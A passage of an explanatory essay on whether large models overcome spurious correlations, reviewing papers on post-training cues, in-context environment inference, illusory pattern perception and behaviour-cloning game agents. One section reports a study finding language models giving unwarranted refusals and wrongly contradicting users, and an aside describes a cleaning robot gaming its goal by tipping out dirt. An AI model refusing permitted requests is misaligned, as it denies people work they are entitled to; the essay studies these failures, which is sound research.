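2. *Unobserved causes.* The dataset leaves out some causes of what it records, so no model can predict it perfectly. A feature that correlates with a missing cause lowers the training error, and ERM therefore favours a model that uses it.
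3. *Concept shift.* The missing causes vary from place to place, so P(Y | X) varies too. Data from more places only give ERM a better estimate of the average relation, even if they include the place where people will use the model.
4. *Use for action.* People then rely on the model to make decisions or control things. Its actions are interventions, and they can create situations that never occurred in the training data.

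If all four premises hold, even a very large model will make serious errors once people rely on it to act. For example, a model that had learned the correlation between wearing shorts and ice cream sales might advise everyone to wear shorts when asked how to increase sales.

People hope that scaling will produce systems that are highly competent, understand human concepts and reason with them. According to the post, the problem most threatens the hope that systems will reason with human concepts. It least threatens competence, though still enough to be worth considering. A system can be useful even if its concepts are flawed. The risk is greater for safety methods that depend on the system having the right concept of its goal, since it might competently pursue the wrong goal, like the cleaning robot that tips out dirt to collect it again.

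The post's third premise, that ERM can never avoid this error without environment labels or a record of the missing cause, is too strong as stated. The inputs of a large model often reveal their environment, as the chest X-rays revealed their hospital, and ERM can then learn a different relation for each environment. A reader commenting on the post suggested two hidden causes that might matter for language models: the web address a text came from and the memory limits of the computer a program was written for. A text's style and subject often indicate what kind of website it came from. The premise still holds for causes that leave no trace in the input.

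### Learning about causes by reading

Another reader objected that the training text is full of statements about causes. It includes general principles, such as "correlation is not causation", and particular facts, such as "the moon causes the tides". A model has to learn some of this to predict the text well. People also learn most of their science from books, without running their own experiments.

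This objection is strong because a report of an experiment contains the result of an intervention, even if the model only reads it. The causal hierarchy theorem concerns data recorded without interventions, so it does not rule out learning about causes from text that includes experimental results. For example, someone who read a report of the switching experiment on the two machines with lights could infer which machine probably had the hidden coin.

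The reply was that a model might learn to imitate human discussions of causes without learning to reason about them robustly, or might fail to use knowledge that it can state. The reader pointed out that GPT-3 could solve mathematical word problems without being fine-tuned for them. Newer models can still fail to use what they know. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

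### Compression and hidden variables

A third objection is based on the idea that learning is compression. On this view, a spurious correlation is a shallow pattern that compresses the data only slightly, while the true causal structure compresses the data well. Larger models compress better, so they should discard the shallow patterns and keep the causal ones.

In the sunny town, the best possible code needs 0.901 bits per person to record who bought ice cream. Using each person's clothing as well reduces this to 0.876 bits. A model that ignored clothing would need about 25,000 more bits for every million people, so compressing the data better means keeping the spurious correlation. If the data also include the weather, the record takes only 0.583 bits per person, and clothing reduces it no further. Compression therefore removes the spurious correlation only when the data contain a better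 predictor, such as the weather.

Large datasets may well contain better evidence, because many documents mention shorts, ice cream and the weather together. But some causal structures compress the data no better than rival structures do, as the example of the two machines with lights shows.

A related objection is that a deep network can infer hidden variables. It might learn that shorts, sunscreen and ice cream go together and represent their common cause, much as Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors he could not see. The reply was that a model trained on fixed data could generate such variables but never determine which were right, and that Mendel himself relied on experiments.

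A network can sometimes recover a latent variable from data, as shorts, ice cream and sunglasses were enough to recover the weather under suitable assumptions. But a network that did so could make good predictions in the cloudy town and still be unable to predict whether handing out shorts would sell more ice cream.

### Fine-tuning and further training

If scaling alone isn't enough, a developer could correct the model after training. Whether this would work is, according to the post, the most important open question and the most uncertain one. Last-layer retraining is encouraging evidence that a network may already represent the right features and need only a small amount of balanced data to start using them.

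Whether a model can overcome spurious correlations by learning from its failures in a new setting depends on how it is trained. Continued training by ERM can replace one spurious correlation with another. If the shop retrains its model on the cloudy town's records, the model will learn that 38 per cent of people in shorts buy ice cream there, and its predictions will be wrong again in the next town with different weather. Good results after each update therefore do not show that the model has stopped relying on spurious correlations.

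Training in which the model acts and observes the results can do more, because it provides interventional data. The post warns that such training may be too slow. If the model's own actions suddenly change conditions, the harm may happen before anyone can retrain it. The post also notes that the model's abilities might improve abruptly if some later stage of training did remove the confusion, which matters for forecasting.

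### Inferring the environment from context

Language models can also adapt to the text or examples supplied with a question without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability to deal with distribution shift. Its method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), repeatedly picks a training environment at random and draws a sequence of examples from it. The model learns to predict each label from the current input and the earlier inputs in the sequence, which serve as context and come without labels.

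With no context, ICRM gives the same predictions as ERM on the pooled data. As the context grows, ICRM approaches the best predictor for the current environment, if the context eventually reveals that environment's relevant features.

The two towns show how this works. Half the people in the sunny town wear shorts, compared with a third in the cloudy one. Suppose the model has trained equally often on both, and now has to predict whether a person in shorts will buy ice cream. If a of the earlier people wore shorts and b did not, the odds that this is the sunny town are

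1.5^(a+1) × 0.75^b

where the extra 1 in the exponent counts the person in question. The prediction is then 0.38 + 0.39 × P(sunny town | context). The table assumes that the earlier people's clothing exactly matches the average for their town.

| Earlier people in the context | Prediction in the sunny town | Prediction in the cloudy town |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
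| 120 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

After data on 120 people, the model gives the correct probability in each town, although the data include neither the town's name nor the weather. This is a good answer to the third premise, because a model trained only to predict has learned different relations for different environments.

It also shows why varied data can help. In a third town where half the people are in the sun, 45 per cent wear shorts, and 68 per cent of those in shorts buy ice cream. A model that has learned only to distinguish the first two towns will eventually classify this town as the sunny one and predict 0.77. A model trained on many towns could learn how the share of buyers changes with the share of people in shorts, and predict 0.68.

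But suppose the next town is a cloudy seaside resort, where only one person in nine is in the sun but half of all people wear shorts whatever the weather. The clothing there looks exactly as it does in the sunny town, so the model predicts 0.77, while the true figure is 0.32. A longer context doesn't help. Neither does adding the resort to the training data, because the model would then predict 0.55 in both places. The example violates the assumption that the context reveals the environment, and it shows the same limit that Ben-David and colleagues proved for unlabelled data.

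Labels in the context would distinguish the sunny town from the resort, because about 15 of 20 people in shorts would buy ice cream in the town and about 6 of 20 would at the resort. Users of language models often include labelled examples in their prompts, so those prompts can contain information that ICRM's unlabelled context lacks.

Gupta and colleagues also give a guarantee for new environments. They assume that each of the two classes forms a Gaussian cluster, and they describe an environment by the frequency, centre and spread of each cluster. Under these assumptions, some in-context method predicts as well as possible in any new environment that is closer to a training environment than to a label-swapped copy of one.

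Suppose that cows average +1 for both build and ground in the training data and camels average −1 for both, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. In the new environment, build is unchanged, but ground averages −g for cows and +g for camels. A long context reveals two clusters, but the model must still identify which one contains the cows. The squared distance from the new environment to the training environment is proportional to (1 + g)², and to the label-swapped copy it is proportional to 4 + (1 − g)². The guarantee requires the first distance to be smaller, so it holds only if g is less than 1.

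At g = 0.9, a method that matches the clusters in this way classifies 91 per cent of the animals correctly, while the ERM rule that adds build and ground classifies 53 per cent correctly. At g = 1.1, the matching method mismatches the two clusters and gets 7 per cent right, while ERM gets 47 per cent. Context can thus correct even a reversed correlation, but the same method can do worse than ERM when the reversal is slightly stronger.

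### Spurious cues in language models

Murray and colleagues studied post-training, the stage in which developers teach a language model behaviours such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. A dataset can also contain accidental correlations between the form of a request and the desired response. Because the dataset seldom specifies all the situations in which the behaviour is wrong, the model may learn to respond to the form.

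The researchers built an automated search for such failures. One language model writes prompts with chosen features, another scores the replies, and the search favours the features of the prompts that produced the worst replies. For each model and type of failure, the researchers examined the 75 prompts and replies that the search returned. In the search for unwarranted refusals, 100 per cent of the replies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a small version of Grok 4.1 were such refusals, but only 1 per cent of those from Claude Opus 4.5 were. Among the commercial models, the share of replies that wrongly contradicted the user ranged from 9 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 52 per cent for Haiku 4.5.

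The search is designed to collect bad replies, so these percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. They do show that such failures exist in large commercial models. Most of the failures recurred when the researchers reworded the prompts and asked again, generally in tens of per cent of replies.

Small changes in wording could still make a large difference. The table shows how often Haiku 4.5 said a correct sum was wrong in 20 attempts at each version of the question.

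| Question | Answered "no" (%) |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100 |
| Does 2+5 equal 7? | 100 |
| Is two+5=7? | 65 |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20 |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0 |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0 |

The training data for Haiku are not public, so nobody outside the company can trace the cause. Murray and colleagues therefore studied Tülu 3, a language model whose developers have released all their post-training data. They looked for training replies that resembled a faulty reply and tallied the features that the prompts for those replies had in common.

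Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, 85 per cent of them in a single coding dataset. In another dataset, 23 per cent of the mathematical questions use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematical datasets, and 65 per cent of the answers use a Python module for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it sometimes invents the output. When researchers added LaTeX to other questions without changing their meaning, the model's use of the module rose by 50 per cent and its accuracy fell.

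A third cue, the layout of the question, affected logical reasoning. The researchers rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the layout of the data-extraction exercises used to train Tülu 3, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70 per cent shorter on average, often a single word without any working, and its performance fell by 14 per cent. Qwen2, which had different post-training data, was hardly affected, so the layout had not simply made the questions harder.

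These comparisons show that the cues affect the model's behaviour, but they do not prove that the suspected examples taught the model to respond to those cues. The researchers tested this for one failure by changing the training data. About 250 examples in Tülu 3's data reject false claims in questions about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model also learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Removing the examples reduced these false denials, as did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims.

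More varied data can therefore solve this kind of problem if they include cases that break the correlation. The question names the inventor and the invention, so no hidden cause prevents the model from answering correctly. The failure is more like the one on Waterbirds, where the bird was visible, than the one in the ice-cream shop. But more examples from the same sources would preserve the correlation, and a developer has to find it before adding counterexamples. Tülu 3's dataset has about 940,000 prompts, and as few as 220 prompts teaching the model who made it were enough to make it sometimes name the same maker for other companies' models.

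Model size made less difference. Murray and colleagues tested three spurious cues on the versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. The smallest version responded to the cues most consistently, but even the largest had clearly learned them, and there was no obvious trend with size. Three cues in one family of models are a small sample, but this is a more direct test of size than comparing different companies' models, which also differ in their data.

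Context helped, though not quite in the way that Gupta and colleagues' theory describes. Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions when other questions and answers came before the test question, even if those earlier answers were unrelated or were themselves rejections. The earlier text probably weakened the cue by making the prompt less like the short questions from which the model had learned to reject claims, without necessarily providing any information about the model's environment. Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany its models, also made failures much rarer but did not eliminate them.

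### Patterns inferred from a prompt

A model can also infer a spurious relation from the information it is given. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted three psychological tasks to compare nine language models with people. They recruited 100 people for each task and collected 100 answers from each model.

In the first task, participants read 39 statements about the good and bad behaviour of two groups of animals, then chose a teammate from one group. The larger group had 18 good and 8 bad behaviours and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportion of good behaviours was the same in both. The second task used the same design with good and bad news about two companies. In the third, participants read about events that might have been connected and gave a rating from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

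| | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller group | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rated connection between events | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Preferring the larger group in the first two tasks can be rational, so the models' choices do not justify Mai and colleagues' interpretation that the models saw a correlation that did not exist. Someone who starts with no idea how common good behaviour is (a uniform prior) should estimate a 67.9 per cent chance of good behaviour in the larger group and 66.7 per cent in the smaller, because the larger sample is stronger evidence that good behaviour is common. A participant who has to choose could therefore reasonably pick the larger group every time.

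In a more convincing control experiment, the researchers made the larger group slightly worse, with 16 good and 8 bad behaviours, so that the same calculation favoured the smaller group. The four models they tested chose the smaller group only 22 to 35 per cent of the time. When the groups were the same size but one behaved better, all four usually chose the better one. The models could use proportions, but the number of statements often outweighed a small difference in proportions.

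The ratings of possible connections also varied with the evidence. GPT-5.2 gave an average of 2.55 when the order of events argued against a connection, 6.24 when the evidence was ambiguous and 6.98 when there was direct evidence for one. It rated connections with ambiguous evidence almost as highly as those with direct evidence, which may have been an error. Asking the models to reason step by step partly corrected this, but their average rating remained 11 per cent above the human participants' average.

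The average rating did not improve steadily from older to newer models. It rose from 4.44 for GPT-3.5 to 5.89 for GPT-4o, fell to 5.54 for GPT-5, and rose to 6.24 for GPT-5.2. These models differ in much more than size, and the tasks measure how they interpret a prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about correlations learned in training. Still, they give some reason to doubt that a model trained on a lot of text about causation will reliably apply what it learned.

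### Scale and causal confusion in game-playing models

The best evidence that scale helps comes from behavioural cloning, the method behind the car that copied its driver's last action. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained models to play three-dimensional video games from recordings of more than 8,300 hours of human play. The recordings pair over 650 million screen images with the player's keyboard and mouse actions, sampled 20 times a second.

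Frequent recording makes a model more likely to learn to copy the previous action, because copying is then right more often. For the car, it is right 98 per cent of the time with ten records a second and 99 per cent with twenty. The researchers could have prevented copying by hiding previous actions from the model, but including them made its play more like a person's.

They trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on between 6 and 100 per cent of the data. They report that larger models and more data made policies rely more on the real causes of the players' actions, both in a simple artificial problem and in the full game-playing models. In the artificial problem, more data and deeper networks both helped, but only for some types of causal reasoning. Network design also mattered. Copying was a serious problem when the model had little data and no separate component for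 turning its output into individual key presses and mouse movements.

The driving example suggests why scale would help. If a small network can predict the driver's actions from images of the road with only 95 per cent accuracy, ERM favours copying. If a larger network trained on more data can reach 99.5 per cent, ERM favours using the road. But if the driver was responding to spoken directions that nobody recorded, no network could reach that accuracy from the images, and copying would keep its advantage.

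The finding is therefore compatible with the forum post's argument, which concerns causes that are missing from the data. The screen shows most of what a player responds to, so the true cause is usually in the data, and a larger model can learn to use it.

Yue and colleagues also collected some of the training data interactively, by letting a trained model play while a person watched, took control when it got stuck and guided it back. These corrections made up less than 1 per cent of the data, but they covered situations that the model's own actions had created, which recordings of people playing would rarely include. Any benefit from them comes from interaction as well as scale.

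Larger models did not always play better. From smallest to largest, the four models scored 24, 21, 28 and 37 hits in a shooting game that the researchers built, after subtracting the hits they received. In a hovercraft race, they took 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds to complete a lap. Each result averages only three attempts, so small differences mean little.

The researchers also found a distribution shift that was nearly invisible to people. The model trained on compressed video but received uncompressed images when it played. Training and play also used different software to shrink the images, though the results looked identical. Because of these differences, the model did much better on recorded data than in play. The researchers fixed this by using the same resizing software for both and varying the colours, blur and position of the training images. The varied data helped because they had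 found the mismatch and varied the relevant properties of the images.

### How far current systems test the argument

The first premise no longer fully describes leading language models. Developers still begin by training a model to predict text from a fixed collection, but they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and is trained to favour those that earn a high reward. These actions can include running programs, searching for information and using other tools. Because such a system has not learned only from fixed data, its success does not refute an argument about offline training, and offline training may not be the cause when it fails.

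Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to experiment. A model trained on machines like the two with lights could learn to switch X on several times before answering. This strategy would work on a machine it had never encountered, whichever way the lights were wired. It works only if the model can experiment and its mistakes would not do serious harm. A medical system, for example, cannot try a treatment on everyone to see whether it helps.

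The reward also depends on the training environments, so a correlation that holds in all of them can survive. Murray and colleagues found that two later stages of Tülu 3's training strengthened some spurious cues and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. One stage used pairs of better and worse replies, and the other was reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that software could check. The invented Python output survived reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though it often led to wrong answers. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning did not involve acting in a wide range of environments, however, so these results are weak evidence about systems that learn with tools.

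*CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of causal thinking in games, gives results for more recent models. It compares an agent set-up with ordinary prompting, using averages over 14 tests.

| Model | As an agent | With prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.5, high setting | 67.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 66.9 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8 | 60.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.5 | 65.2 |

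The agent set-up helped GPT-5.5 but made almost no difference to the other four models. The reported margins range from 4 to 12 points, so even the gains for GPT-5.5 are uncertain. The comparison is also about how people use a model after training, while the forum post's argument is about how they train it. To separate the two, researchers would have to give copies of one model the same offline training, let only some of them learn by acting, and then test them all where a known correlation no longer holds.
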